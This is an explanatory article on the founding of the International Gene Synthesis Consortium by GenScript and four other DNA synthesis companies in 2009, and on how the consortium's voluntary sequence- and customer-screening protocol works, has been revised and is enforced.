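# GenScript and the Founding of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium

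## How GenScript and four competitors formed the consortium

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) is a group of companies that make synthetic DNA to order. Its members check what each customer has ordered, and who the customer is, before they ship anything. Five competitors founded the group in 2009: Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GeneArt, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT). No law required them to form it or to write and follow its common rules, the Harmonized Screening Protocol, which are an example of industry self-governance.

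### What a gene synthesis company sells

In gene synthesis, machines make a gene-length piece of DNA chemically by joining its building blocks, called nucleotides, in the order a customer specifies. A company or institution that does this work for others is called a provider. *Double-Edged DNA*, a 2010 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* on governing the industry, put the number of firms selling gene-length DNA at about 50, most of them in the United States, Germany and China.

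Customers order a gene by entering its sequence on the provider's website and paying, often by credit card. The provider makes the DNA, checks its sequence, inserts it into a loop of DNA that bacteria can copy, and sends it by express mail. According to SynBioBeta's *GenScript's IPO Raises $67 Million* (2016), GenScript's budget price was then 23 cents per nucleotide, or about $230 for a gene a thousand nucleotides long, and its fastest service took four days. Most buyers are scientists at universities, government laboratories and drug companies, who use the genes to study cells and develop vaccines and medicines.

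The same service could also supply a gene from a dangerous virus or bacterium. United States law controls who may possess or transfer certain pathogens and toxins, known as Select Agents. Officials feared that an unauthorized person might order a Select Agent's genetic material over the internet instead. The fear had some basis, since scientists had recreated infectious poliovirus in 2002.

Providers have two defences. In sequence screening, they compare the ordered sequence with known ones to see whether it is a sequence of concern, meaning one linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. If it is, the order needs further review before synthesis. In customer screening, they check who the buyer is and whether the buyer has a legitimate use for the order.

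That review is the difficult step, because harmful and harmless microbes share many ordinary genes and software therefore flags orders that pose no risk. Even when the match is real, the buyer is usually doing medical research. In July 2009 a Japanese government laboratory asked Blue Heron for part of the genome of a recently discovered virus, presumably to work on a vaccine. Blue Heron's staff looked into the order, judged it legitimate and filled it. By 2010, Issues in Science and Technology reported, the company's system had detected a large number of pathogen sequences, but its reviewers had yet to find a customer with malicious intent. In 2009 the industry split over whether it was worth paying experts to examine matches that nearly always came from legitimate orders.

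### GenScript and where it makes its genes

GenScript started in New Jersey in 2002. Its *Gene Synthesis Service Handbook* (2022) dates the company's gene synthesis service to 2003 and its research and manufacturing headquarters in Nanjing, China, to 2004. The handbook lists the next dedicated gene synthesis base in 2017, in Zhenjiang, also in China. Most of the genes GenScript sold in 2009 therefore very likely came from Nanjing.

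GenScript has since expanded production to more locations. BioPharm International's *GenScript Opens New Gene Synthesis Center in New Jersey* (2021) reported the opening of the company's first automated manufacturing site in the United States, in Piscataway. *GenScript sets up state of art manufacturing facility in Singapore*, from Singapore's Economic Development Board, announced another manufacturing site, for genes and proteins. GenScript's *2025 Annual Report* lists life-science production facilities in the United States, Singapore and mainland China.

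The location of GenScript's operations has become politically sensitive. In 2025, a United States congressional committee on the Chinese Communist Party issued a letter about the company. The chief executive, Sherry Shao (2025), responded in *Statement From GenScript CEO* by stressing GenScript's New Jersey founding and its "deep U.S. roots". In 2009, location mattered because a rule that applied only to factories on American soil would have missed most of what GenScript made, whereas a promise by the company could cover Nanjing as well as New Jersey.

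### Screening before 2009

Some providers had begun screening years earlier, each in its own way. Blue Heron, founded in 2001 in Bothell, Washington, at first checked only its customers. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, it also began screening sequences with a program called Blackwatch, which compared orders with the DNA of known pathogens.

In 2005 the magazine New Scientist asked 16 firms whether they screened their orders, and 12 replied. Five screened every order, four screened some and three screened none. Even if the four firms that did not reply had screened everything, seven of the 16 would have left some or all orders unscreened.

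The first attempt at common practice came in the summer of 2006, when Blue Heron, GeneArt, IDT, Codon Devices, Coda Genomics, BaseClear and Bioneer formed the International Consortium for Polynucleotide Synthesis. Three of these seven firms later helped found the IGSC. Neither GenScript nor DNA2.0 was among the seven. The group worked with the FBI on a pilot project, which by October 2007 had given companies a channel for reporting suspicious orders. The consortium faded after that. It relied on volunteer labour, and nobody was responsible for keeping it going.

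The reporting channel outlasted it. In September 2010, Damon Terrill, an IDT lawyer speaking for the IGSC, told a United States presidential commission that none of the five member companies had yet needed to use the channel. He still considered it a gain that each company now knew exactly whom to call (Terrill, 2010, *IGSC Presentation*).

A second group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), had formed in Germany in April 2007. Its founders were five German companies: ATG:biosynthetics, Biomax Informatics, Entelechon, febit Holding and Sloning BioTechnology. A year later they invited experts from Europe and the United States to a workshop in Munich to discuss a uniform code for screening orders and customers. The members agreed that they should not compete on biosecurity and promised to pool their resources. By mid-2008 they were circulating a draft code of conduct.

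### The standards dispute of 2009

Under the IASB's approach, software would find matches and a trained person would assess them. In mid-2009 DNA2.0 and GeneArt, which Issues in Science and Technology describes as the two largest suppliers of synthetic genes, proposed eliminating the human review. A computer would screen every order against a set but frequently updated list of sequences related to virulence. Supporters called this fast and cheap because companies would not have to pay experts to work out what a close match did. Critics objected that it was less capable than the screening already in use.

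Cost added to the disagreement, because a provider that paid for expert review had an expense that a competitor relying on software alone did not. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in the journal Nature that one company with a lower standard could lead the others to lower theirs. He called the contest "a standards war that is a race to the bottom", in a story that the blog Cool Science News reposted as *Keeping Genes Out Of Terrorists' Hands* (2009). Maurer was not neutral, since he had helped formulate the IASB code, but one could share his concern without taking the IASB's side.

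By September 2009, the supporters of the automated plan had backed away from it. DNA2.0 and GeneArt looked for another alternative to the IASB's code in what *Issues in Science and Technology* calls "secret meetings" with other large providers. That same month, the heads of the two firms, Minshull and Wagner (2009), signed a joint letter in *Nature Biotechnology*, "Preventing the misuse of gene synthesis".

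The IASB finished its code in early November, at a workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts. GeneArt and Blue Heron sent representatives but DNA2.0 did not, according to Lok's *Gene-makers put forward security standards*. The final code required a molecular biologist or similar expert to assess each match, and a company could fill an order with a genuine match only after people had verified that the customer was legitimate. The participants could not agree on whether companies should also try to establish what a requested gene does, so they let each firm decide. Edward You of the FBI said, "Everyone's struggling with this issue," and doubted that a meeting in a hotel conference room could resolve it.

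All five IASB members adopted the code. Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* (2009) names Shanghai Generay Biotech, a Chinese company, as the first signatory from outside the association. The IASB also planned a seal of approval that compliant firms could show to customers. It intended to certify these firms every year and was considering test orders to check whether they screened.

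Blue Heron and GeneArt declined to sign. They had told Lok that their own screening practice differed little from the code. The dispute had shifted from how to screen to who would decide, and the two companies objected to a provision that left the technical details to a future group of experts over whom the participating companies would have no direct control.

About two weeks after the Cambridge workshop, the five founders announced the IGSC. Their joint press release, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, is still on the website of DNA2.0, now called ATUM. The firms, which claimed about 80 percent of world capacity, promised to apply one protocol with five parts: sequence screening, customer screening, record keeping, refusing and reporting suspect orders, and compliance with the law. The protocol required a human expert to review any sequence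 associated with pathogenicity. DNA2.0 and GeneArt had wanted to remove human review a few months earlier, but now accepted it. Issues in Science and Technology found the two standards "remarkably similar", with only minor differences.

Accounts of the founding give two dates, and both are right because they refer to different events. Terrill told the commission that the five companies came together in September 2009 and announced on 19 November that they had adopted the protocol. *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009), published by European Biotechnology Science and Industry News on 20 November, also dates the announcement to 19 November. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the American engineering biology research consortium EBRC, gives only the year.

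Terrill also traced the agreement to an FBI conference in San Francisco in the fall of 2009, where all five companies saw that they could share computing resources, experience with customers and methods for judging matches. They had already been dealing together with the United States health department over its draft screening guidance, which came out eight days after their own announcement, and Terrill thought this had done much to bring them together. Terrill did not mention the dispute with the IASB in the testimony. But the September date falls in the period in which Issues in Science and Technology places the private meetings, so the two accounts probably describe the same talks from different sides.

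### GenScript's part

GenScript was certainly a founder, as the announcement, Terrill's testimony and press reports of the time all name it as one. It is much harder to establish what GenScript did in that role.

Nick Yan, vice president for marketing at GenScript USA, spoke for the company in the announcement. He said that each of the five companies had spent several years building its own screening and had taken part in wider discussions with government agencies, policy organisations and scientists. Real gains in biosecurity needed common practices, he said, and for that reason "we have drafted a harmonized screening protocol and decided to form the IGSC". This is the most direct known statement about the drafting by anyone from GenScript, and "we" refers to all five firms. No known public source separates GenScript's share of the work from that of the other four.

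The other founders' roles are better documented. DNA2.0 and GeneArt led the search for an alternative to the IASB code. Blue Heron and IDT hosted FBI agents, who saw their facilities and met their managers and scientists. IDT and GeneArt sent the consortium's two representatives to the presidential commission. Blue Heron's early screening system is described in fair detail, but for GenScript's there are only general assurances from Yan and Terrill that every member had one. GenScript may have played a smaller part than the others, or its part may have been recorded less fully.

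GenScript's later statements add little about its part in forming the consortium. On a web page about its partners, the company writes that it "cofounded" the IGSC in September 2009 and describes the group's purpose almost word for word as the original press release did. The two timelines in its 2022 handbook omit the consortium. Under 2009 they list an outside investment and the company's rise to "the world's preeminent gene synthesis supplier". Issues in Science and Technology did not give it that rank in coverage published much nearer the time. Jeffrey Hung, another vice president, told SynBioBeta in 2016 that the benefit of membership lay in "concerted efforts" with other companies to reinforce good practice, which is a reason to belong to the group but doesn't explain what GenScript did to create it.

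### The charge of closed drafting

The sharpest criticism of the IGSC was about how its founders wrote the protocol. Any firm could help draft the IASB code, but the IGSC protocol was written in secret by, in the words of Issues in Science and Technology, "a self-selected group" of the suppliers with the largest market share. The consortium then urged every provider to adopt the protocol, although only members would have a say in later changes. Smaller American and European firms worried that nobody would consider their interests. The criticism applies to GenScript as much as to the other founders, however much of the protocol it drafted.

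The order of events gives the charge some support. If the five firms joined together in September, as Terrill testified, GeneArt and Blue Heron were already partners in a separate group when they went to Cambridge in November. There a GeneArt manager told Lok that the company was "evaluating" the IASB code, and Blue Heron was also said to be assessing it. Both statements may have been true, but neither indicated to the other participants that a second standard was two weeks away.

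Most of the firms' statements in their own defence predate the published criticism, so they answer it only indirectly. At the Cambridge workshop John Mulligan, Blue Heron's chief scientific officer, said that competitors find it hard to agree on anything. Companies might sign different documents, he said, but "it's going to come to the same thing". He was right about the substance of screening, since the two texts soon turned out to be similar. His argument was less reassuring to Robert Mikulak of the State Department, who had told the same meeting that a single code would help persuade other governments and companies to follow.

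In the announcement, Terrill also encouraged all gene synthesis companies to adopt the IGSC's approach and invited "any company with significant business in gene synthesis" to join. The word "significant" allowed the consortium to turn away the small firms that had complained. Small providers could still adopt the rules, but only members had a say in changing them.

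## How the screening protocol works and how it has been revised

The protocol has five parts, which apply from the time a customer submits a sequence. Two of them, sequence screening and customer screening, determine whether the company makes the gene.

### One order under the 2009 rules

The company first compared the complete DNA sequence with two databases. One was the Regulated Pathogen Database, the IGSC's private collection of sequences from organisms and toxins on government control lists. The other was a public database such as GenBank, the US National Institutes of Health's collection of DNA sequences. Terrill told the presidential commission that members also checked orders from the United States against the Select Agent list.

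The company then used software to work out which proteins the ordered DNA could produce and compare them with known proteins. It did this because different stretches of DNA can carry instructions for building the same protein.

A human expert reviewed any match. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, by RAND researchers Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), describes three options: the expert could accept the order, accept it subject to further checks on the customer, or reject it. But members had to reject any sequence that encoded an infectious virus or a working toxin on the Select Agent list, as Issues in Science and Technology reported. The expert's judgement mattered for smaller pieces, which researchers often need and which, EBRC notes, are generally harmless by themselves.

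Every customer had to give an institution, a shipping address, a country, a telephone number and an email address, and the company checked the name against national databases. If the order contained Select Agent genes or sequences under export control, the company also verified the customer independently and asked what the material was for. *Screening State of Play*, a 2024 study based on 18 interviews with providers and other stakeholders, found that providers can screen the sequence and the customer at the same time, though some screen the customer before accepting an order.

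Blue Heron filled the vaccine-related order in July 2009, four months before the protocol, but the company's own procedure already had the same main steps. Once the software flagged a sequence, an expert assessed the risk, checked the customer's identity, confirmed that the intended use was legitimate and made sure that someone had dealt with any safety concerns. The software correctly identified the sequence as coming from a dangerous virus, and the company was also right to ship the order. That decision depended on who wanted the genes and why, which could not be determined by comparing sequences.

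The sources disagree on what the protocol required of a company that remained suspicious of an order. Issues in Science and Technology reported that the company had to deny the order and notify the FBI or another law enforcement authority. The founders' announcement on ATUM's website says only that members "reserve the right to refuse to fill any order and to notify authorities", and Terrill used nearly the same words a year later. The difference would matter most in a doubtful case, where a company with only a right to refuse could still decide to make the sale.

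Members later began to warn one another as well. Diggans and Leproust (2019) wrote in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* that each IGSC company alerts the others to any order that causes significant concern, so that a customer whom one company turns away cannot go to another unnoticed. Both authors worked for Twist Bioscience, an American provider that was a member and officer of the consortium.

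Whatever the outcome, the company kept its screening, customer and order records for at least eight years, which matches the time limit for American prosecutors to bring charges under the relevant law on biological agents.

### The private database

The founders' announcement made the Regulated Pathogen Database sound like a working tool, but members were still building it in the spring of 2010. Until it was ready, Epstein and colleagues note, each company screened against its own database. The five firms therefore spent their first months applying shared rules with separate lists of sequences.

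The database draws on lists that governments had already published. They include the Select Agent list and the control list of the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate their export controls. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, adds the European Union's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. (Berman calls the compilation the Restricted Pathogen Database, a name the IGSC has also used.)

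Although the sequences in the database are public, the IGSC keeps the compilation private. Terrill told the commission in 2010 that the IGSC worried someone could misuse a single collection of all the sequences. Terrill said the IGSC neither added to the underlying data nor removed anything on its own initiative, and would hand the database over if an appropriate authority asked for it.

Terrill also asked governments to consider supporting an official database, designed for screening and updated as new sequences became known. The IGSC's own database could only follow the official lists, which governments had written to control organisms and exports. A single official database would also have given providers outside the consortium the same reference as its members.

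The United States government declined a similar request when it completed its screening guidance in October 2010. Officials said that nobody yet had objective criteria for deciding which sequences from unlisted organisms were dangerous. A National Academies study published that August had similarly found that scientists could not predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease.

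The industry's request for a government database of harmful sequences came up again ten years later, in 2020, when the health department asked how it should revise its guidance. Respondents said that companies had applied the guidance inconsistently because there was no official list. In its revised guidance of 2023, the department conceded that a full database "may not yet exist" and encouraged industry consortia to keep developing one.

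Within the IGSC, Diggans and Leproust thought the drawbacks of secrecy outweighed its benefits, and they called for a public database of which sequences can cause harm and how. They argued that a list of genes is not a recipe, and that restricting access would also limit how many people could work on better screening. They compared this to computer security, where public catalogues of known software flaws help defenders, but admitted that software flaws are much easier to fix than vulnerabilities to disease. Their proposal went well beyond the IGSC's compilation of official lists, so it would also have increased the risk that worried Terrill.

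### The government's "best match" method

In November 2009 the U.S. government also published a draft of its own voluntary recommendations, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009). One of its main aims was to help companies fill orders without breaking existing rules on Select Agents. The draft covered warning signs in a customer's behaviour more fully than the protocol did, and it recommended a simpler test for screening sequences, called best match.

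Under best match, a company takes each stretch of 200 base pairs (200 nucleotides on each of DNA's two strands) in an order and finds the known sequence that most resembles it. If the closest sequence belongs to a Select Agent, and no unregulated organism matches equally well, the company investigates. For foreign orders it also considers the Commerce Control List, which names goods subject to American export controls. The company runs the test on both the DNA and the proteins it could encode. Cells read DNA three nucleotides at a time, so reading can start at any of three positions on either strand, which gives six translations to check.

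Dangerous and harmless microbes share some ordinary genes. Under this method, if a harmless species' version matches the ordered sequence as closely as a dangerous species' version does, the order passes without expert review.

Critics attacked the best-match method at an American Association for the Advancement of Science workshop in January 2010. They considered it weaker than the IGSC protocol or the rival IASB code because it could not identify dangerous sequences from organisms outside the Select Agent list, such as newly emerged viruses. Blue Heron's order had been for genes from a virus discovered only the year before. One participant predicted that companies that favoured fast, cheap screening would adopt best match as soon as the government endorsed it, and that competition would then push the others to follow.

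How much stronger the IGSC protocol was than the government's draft depends on how one reads it. Issues in Science and Technology said the protocol sent any sequence associated with pathogenicity to an expert. In Epstein and colleagues' narrower reading, only sequences from agents regulated in the United States or the European Union could lead to extra checks on the customer, whereas the government's draft left companies free to look further. The two readings may describe different steps, since the initial sequence comparison covered every organism in a public databank and the closer customer check did not. But if the narrower reading is right, the protocol's advantage came mostly from using more lists.

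The government kept to its own lists partly because they already had legal force, so companies would not have to decide for themselves what was dangerous. It would also have been strange to restrict the DNA of an organism that anyone could lawfully buy or ship. Officials considered a broader test that would report every organism whose similarity to the order passed a set level, but they rejected it because it needed far more expert time and a cut-off that nobody could justify. The final guidance of October 2010 kept the best-match test.

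On the day of the workshop, the IGSC called the draft largely consistent with its protocol, and Terrill later promised that members would adopt the final text in full. In 2019, Diggans and Leproust wrote that all current screening systems looked for a best match to an organism on a control list. The workshop participant had been right that the method would spread, but the fear of a general decline in standards was harder to confirm, because the providers in *Screening State of Play* still sent such matches to a person for review.

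### The revisions of 2017, 2020 and 2024

The protocol did not change for eight years. Version 2.0 is dated 19 November 2017, the anniversary of the original announcement. The consortium publicised it on 3 January 2018 in a press release, *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Updates Screening Protocols for Synthetic DNA Products* (2018), which presented the new version partly as a way for companies to comply with the government's guidance.

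Its clearest new commitment was that members would not make any sequence whose best match is variola, the virus that causes smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980. This applied regardless of the customer's credentials, whereas a legitimate laboratory could still obtain genes from other regulated pathogens after the proper checks.

By then the shared database was in use, and version 2.0 required it to be updated every year. Members could use methods other than best match, and human reviewers had to interpret ambiguous results. Version 2.0 also allowed members to sell genes from regulated pathogens only to genuine government laboratories, universities, non-profit research institutions and industrial laboratories that could show they did legitimate research.

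Epstein and colleagues treat these customer rules as an advance on the 2009 text. Diggans and Leproust, who knew the consortium from the inside, describe them as part of the protocol from the start. They call everything in the 2017 revision apart from the smallpox pledge "minor edits". By their account, members were already doing most of what version 2.0 set out.

A smaller revision, version 2.1, followed on 5 May 2020 and added a recommendation to screen oligonucleotide pools, which are mixtures of many different short pieces of DNA. Until then the protocol had dealt mainly with gene-length orders.

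The IGSC released Version 3.0 on 3 September 2024, after the health department revised its guidance in 2023 and the White House issued a screening framework for federally funded research in 2024. The IGSC said it wanted to provide "specificity and context" for screening systems and to bring the protocol closer to the new government documents. The new version set out the laws that apply to providers and explained how to judge whether a customer has a legitimate need for a sequence of concern. The customer should seem knowledgeable and consistent, and the provider needs enough expertise to follow the research.

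Version 3.0 still required members to keep every sequence screening result for at least eight years, although the government's guidance now required only three. It also barred them from selling DNA from regulated pathogens to distributors or resellers unless those businesses identified the end users and showed that they complied with the rules. Checking the immediate buyer is of little use if that buyer then passes the DNA to someone unknown to the provider.

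Version 3.0 is the latest version listed in Epstein and colleagues' June 2026 history. It predates NSTM-6, the United States screening policy of 5 November 2026, by more than two years.

### From 200 base pairs to 50

The most demanding change in version 3.0 was to the length of DNA that members screen. The government's 2009 draft guidance had applied only to double-stranded DNA of at least 200 base pairs. Officials reasoned that it was much harder to build a dangerous agent from shorter pieces, and that screening them would burden the companies that sold them. Some commenters called the figure too short and others called it arbitrary, and the government agreed that it was arbitrary. Its final guidance recommended screening every order for double-stranded DNA of any length, but kept 200 base pairs as the shortest sequence of concern that a company had to be able to find inside a longer order.

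IGSC members worked to a similar limit. *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, 2017) described them as screening double-stranded orders of more than 200 base pairs. But providers were making more and more short DNA, and when the government consulted on its guidance in 2020, respondents broadly supported lowering the limit to 40 or 50 nucleotides. The 2023 guidance and the 2024 framework both set it at 50 nucleotides, to take effect in 2026.

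Version 3.0 followed the same timetable. It required members to screen every sequence of 200 base pairs or more and to lower that threshold to 50 by 2026. In April 2026, Berman still described the change as under way, so it is uncertain whether every member has completed it.

A shorter limit catches more dangerous sequences but also raises more false alarms, because a short stretch is more likely to appear in harmless organisms too. Someone then has to examine each result. Diggans and Leproust wrote that this work generally requires a doctorate in bioinformatics, and that screening makes up a growing share of a gene's price as synthesis gets cheaper. The cost of expert review, which had split the industry in 2009, therefore became more pressing as the screening standard became stricter.

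### GenScript's screening and the performance of the tools

As a member, GenScript has agreed to follow these rules, but much less is public about how it does so. Berman cites the company as an example of an IGSC member that "performs screening" in a country that does not require it, but gives no details. In the 2009 announcement, Yan did not describe GenScript's software or say how many people reviewed its matches.

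The protocol sets common duties but leaves each company to build a screening system or hire a contractor, so membership does not fill this gap. Diggans and Leproust note that each company keeps the details of its system private. Applicants to the consortium must try their systems on a set of test sequences, but two members can follow the same protocol and still differ in what their software flags and how their experts judge the results.

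An IGSC working group set out to build a standard set of test sequences. Its report, *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* (2024), explains that ambiguous definitions of risk also make a screening program's accuracy hard to assess. If experts disagree about whether a sequence is dangerous, they cannot agree on whether a program was right to flag it.

Similarity to known sequences is also a weaker guide to danger when proteins are designed with AI. Developers have updated their software in response, and Horvitz (2026) tested four of the updated tools in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, and further upgrades improved the other two. Existing software can therefore meet the 50-nucleotide standard, but providers benefit only if they use a tool that performs this well. Horvitz, Microsoft's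 chief scientific officer, still considered it urgent to develop other approaches to screening.

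## What voluntary membership secures and where it falls short

For most of the IGSC's history, no law required providers to use a screening tool. Companies that joined promised to follow the consortium's protocol. The value of that promise depends partly on how well members keep it and partly on what companies outside the consortium do.

### Joining the consortium

According to EBRC, a provider must pass a test of its ability to screen before it can join the consortium, but it does not have to retake the test later. The consortium then relies on the member's commitment to the protocol.

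Even the entry test may be looser than it sounds. The interviews for *Screening State of Play*, held in late 2023, included four organisations that were still setting up their synthesis business and screening procedures, all of them already IGSC members. Diggans and Leproust note that the consortium also helps applicants build their screening systems, so these four may have passed the test with unfinished ones. Published accounts describe the test as a step for applicants and leave open whether GenScript and the other founders ever took it.

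The group grew slowly at first. It became a non-profit corporation in California in April 2015. IGSC's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Adds New Global Members To Advance Biosecurity Objectives* (2017) announced three members that had joined since then: the gene synthesis arm of the Chinese company BGI, the Korean company Bioneer, and the University of Edinburgh's Genome Foundry, the first academic member. DiEuliis and colleagues counted 11 members that summer. The group had 23 by 2022 and, according to Berman, 36 in 2026.

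Not all members of the consortium have a say in its rules. Gene synthesis companies can become voting members, while smaller companies, non-profits and universities can become associates. Berman puts the threshold for a vote at $5 million a year. The small firms that objected to the closed drafting of 2009 can now join, but probably still without a vote.

Besides a good reputation, members get access to the Regulated Pathogen Database, which saves a new company from building its own, and they learn from one another how to deal with changing rules. However, the consortium does not require them to use its warning system for suspicious orders, and only one member mentioned it unprompted in the interviews.

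### Tucker's case for self-governance

Jonathan Tucker, the biological weapons specialist who wrote the 2010 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that voluntary rules suited this industry better than law. Regulations are slow to write and hard to change, whereas companies could revise their own rules as the technology developed. What has happened since supports his argument only modestly. The IGSC did not revise its protocol for eight years, although the US health department took longer, 13 years, to revise its guidance.

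Tucker's economic argument was more original. He believed that a gene synthesis firm that stopped screening would save little and could lose a lot. He thought this made the industry different from many others, where each firm does best by breaking a common rule while its competitors obey it, but all end up worse off if every firm breaks it. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

Screening was cheap compared with the other costs of making DNA, so a firm could not undercut its competitors by dropping it. A firm also could not survive on the orders that others refused, because pathogen sequences made up only about 1 percent of the market.

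The possible losses from not screening were larger. Research institutions and drug companies buy a lot of DNA and can insist on screening, as AstraZeneca already did. Tucker expected price competition to drive small producers out of business, leaving a few large suppliers to compete for the same big customers. A careless supplier also risked a lawsuit if someone used its DNA in an attack. Following accepted guidelines would let a supplier show it had taken reasonable care. Tucker admitted that victims would first have to trace the DNA to its maker, which would be difficult.

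Maurer, who had warned in 2009 of a race to the bottom, drew a similar conclusion about customers. He observed that screening is not really voluntary if companies do it because they cannot compete otherwise. His two remarks are compatible only if buyers punish suppliers with lower standards. Nature's editors, whom Tucker quoted, also wanted customers to put pressure on companies that refused to cooperate, but called this "just a hope."

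### What happens as DNA gets cheaper

Tucker's argument holds only if screening remains a small part of the price, but screening's share grows when synthesis gets cheaper and expert review does not. DiEuliis and colleagues warned in 2017 that screening could make companies uncompetitive, and *Safety by design*, published in 2023, describes the same disadvantage.

Suppose a provider spends an average of $5 per order on screening, mostly on expert review, and each order is for one gene. Screening then costs 0.5 percent of the price of a $1,000 gene, 2.5 percent for a $200 gene, and 10 percent for a $50 gene.

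Suppose the provider needs a profit of 10 percent. On the $50 gene, the profit is $5, the same as the cost of screening. A competitor that had the same production costs but did not screen could charge $45 and still earn $5. On the $1,000 gene, it could cut its price only to $995 before earning less than the provider that screens, and few customers would change supplier to save $5.

Actual costs seem to be nearer the low end of this range. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, published in July 2026, cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that a customer is legitimate. That would be roughly half a percent of GenScript's 2016 budget price for a gene of a thousand nucleotides, though the figure excludes sequence screening. An industry representative told Williams and Kane (*Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, 2023) that a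 team of reviewers with doctorates added more than 1 percent to at least one company's costs.

One percent can still matter to a company with thin margins. Williams and Kane also describe a large provider that had resisted joining the IGSC because it could not afford to build and staff a screening system. Tucker had expected screening to pay for itself at such a company.

The members in *Screening State of Play* were less concerned about cost. Three with in-house systems did not think screening was very costly, and many of those that did notice the cost called it reasonable compared with the cost of making something dangerous. Seven organisations passed at least part of the cost of screening or of import and export procedures on to customers. These answers show that a company can screen and stay in business, but they come mostly from companies that had already chosen to screen.

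The pressure also varies across the industry. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) distinguishes the bulk market from the market for long or difficult sequences, where production is so demanding that screening is a small part of a company's costs. It lists GenScript among about four companies that control much of the bulk market, with IDT, Twist and Thermo Fisher. Price competition is strong there, but companies of that size can spread the fixed costs of screening over many orders. Hovde and colleagues, who favour mandatory screening, consider all four well able to pay for it.

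Tucker was therefore largely right that screening is cheap, and the argument still holds fairly well for GenScript. It is weakest for companies that sell cheap DNA at lower volumes than GenScript, and they have the most reason to stay outside the consortium.

### Where the 80 percent figure comes from

The usual answer to concern about companies outside the IGSC is that its members hold about 80 percent of world capacity. The founders made this claim about themselves in their 2009 announcement on ATUM's website. The trade magazine GEN reported the figure as 80 percent of all synthesized genes, and Tucker wrote of more than 80 percent of the market. These are different quantities, since a company may leave capacity unused or sell its genes for less than others do.

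The number has hardly changed since. DiEuliis and colleagues gave it as 80 percent of the market in 2017, when the consortium had 11 members. The IGSC repeated the claim about capacity in 2018, and Berman still reports about 80 percent of the market with 36 members. The share could have stayed the same if the rest of the industry grew as fast as the consortium, but people may also have kept repeating the first estimate.

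No one appears to have published an independent measurement. EBRC wrote in 2022 that the proportion of synthetic DNA that companies screen was unknown, and attributed the 80 percent figure to the IGSC. Williams and Kane found "no hard evidence" for a related claim, that companies screen 80 percent of orders, but thought it reasonable because the IGSC included the ten largest companies. Hovde and colleagues cite an expert estimate that 20 percent of orders go unscreened, which also implies that 80 percent are screened.

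Even if the five founders did have about 80 percent of the capacity, they were only five of some 50 firms in the market in 2009. Each founder had 16 percent of the capacity on average, while the other 45 or so firms averaged less than half a percent each.

The members' share of capacity roughly indicates how many ordinary orders go to a member. It is a much weaker measure of protection, because a person with harmful intentions needs only one willing seller. Tucker accepted this point and wrote that even one company outside the rules "reduces security everywhere". Berman calls it the weakest-link problem. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) adds that many providers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen. Some companies outside the IGSC do screen, so its members' share differs from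 the share of DNA that is screened.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has a good reply to the weakest-link argument. It argues that screening can work well with less than full coverage as long as buyers can't tell which providers screen. A buyer who cannot be sure of avoiding refusal or detection may decide not to try. But the institute thinks roughly 80 percent of commercial providers would have to screen before the risk fell meaningfully. If that means 80 percent of companies, a consortium with 80 percent of capacity could still fall far short, as the founders did in 2009.

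### Who checks the members

The consortium's influence over its members is also limited. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) sets out four elements that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses to describe how an industry can show that it meets a standard: a requirement, a test of whether a company meets it, a declaration of the result and continued checks afterwards. The IGSC has a requirement in its protocol and a test at entry. After that, members vouch for themselves, and the consortium does not require them to be tested again.

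Some members do test their own screening. Seven of the 18 organisations in *Screening State of Play* evaluated their procedures regularly or at random, often with test sequences. Others thought this unnecessary because their staff would notice errors when reviewing flagged orders. That review can reveal false alarms, but a dangerous sequence the software misses never reaches the reviewer. Berman also cites a 2024 demonstration by MIT researchers that hazardous genetic material was still easy to order.

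Outside inspection would be possible. One provider in Germany told the interviewers that the authorities there audited it, sometimes without notice, and EBRC heard that some companies had hired private teams to evaluate their screening. But companies are wary of disclosure, and only two of the IGSC organisations interviewed were willing to share their full screening procedures.

Berman's other main complaint is that nobody enforces the rules. Members would answer that companies have plenty to lose even without a formal penalty. DiEuliis and colleagues trace the IGSC's founding partly to worries about legal liability, and industry representatives have said that even a near miss could badly damage the whole industry's reputation. These risks give companies a strong reason to avoid a scandal, but less reason to fix a weakness that outsiders can't see.

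Members also differ in how they carry out the protocol. Some of this variation reflects well on self-governance, because some companies do more than they promised. Eleven of the organisations interviewed kept their records for ten years or more, or had never deleted any, although the protocol commits members to only eight years. A single legal standard might have given them less reason to go further.

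The differences in reporting to the police were more worrying. Seven organisations knew they could take a concern to the FBI, but only four were certain that company procedure called for it. Terrill's assurance in 2010 that every member knew whom to call may have been true of five companies, but it was no longer true of the larger, more international membership of 2023. Some of those without a procedure said they had never needed one. The companies that agreed to an interview were probably among the most careful, so practice elsewhere may well be worse.

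### Certification and free tools

Several proposals would address these weaknesses while keeping participation voluntary. The oldest is certification, which the IASB had already planned for its own code. Tucker suggested that industry associations hire outside contractors to review each company's screening and renew its certificate every year or two. The IGSC could have added such a review to its entry test without waiting for a government.

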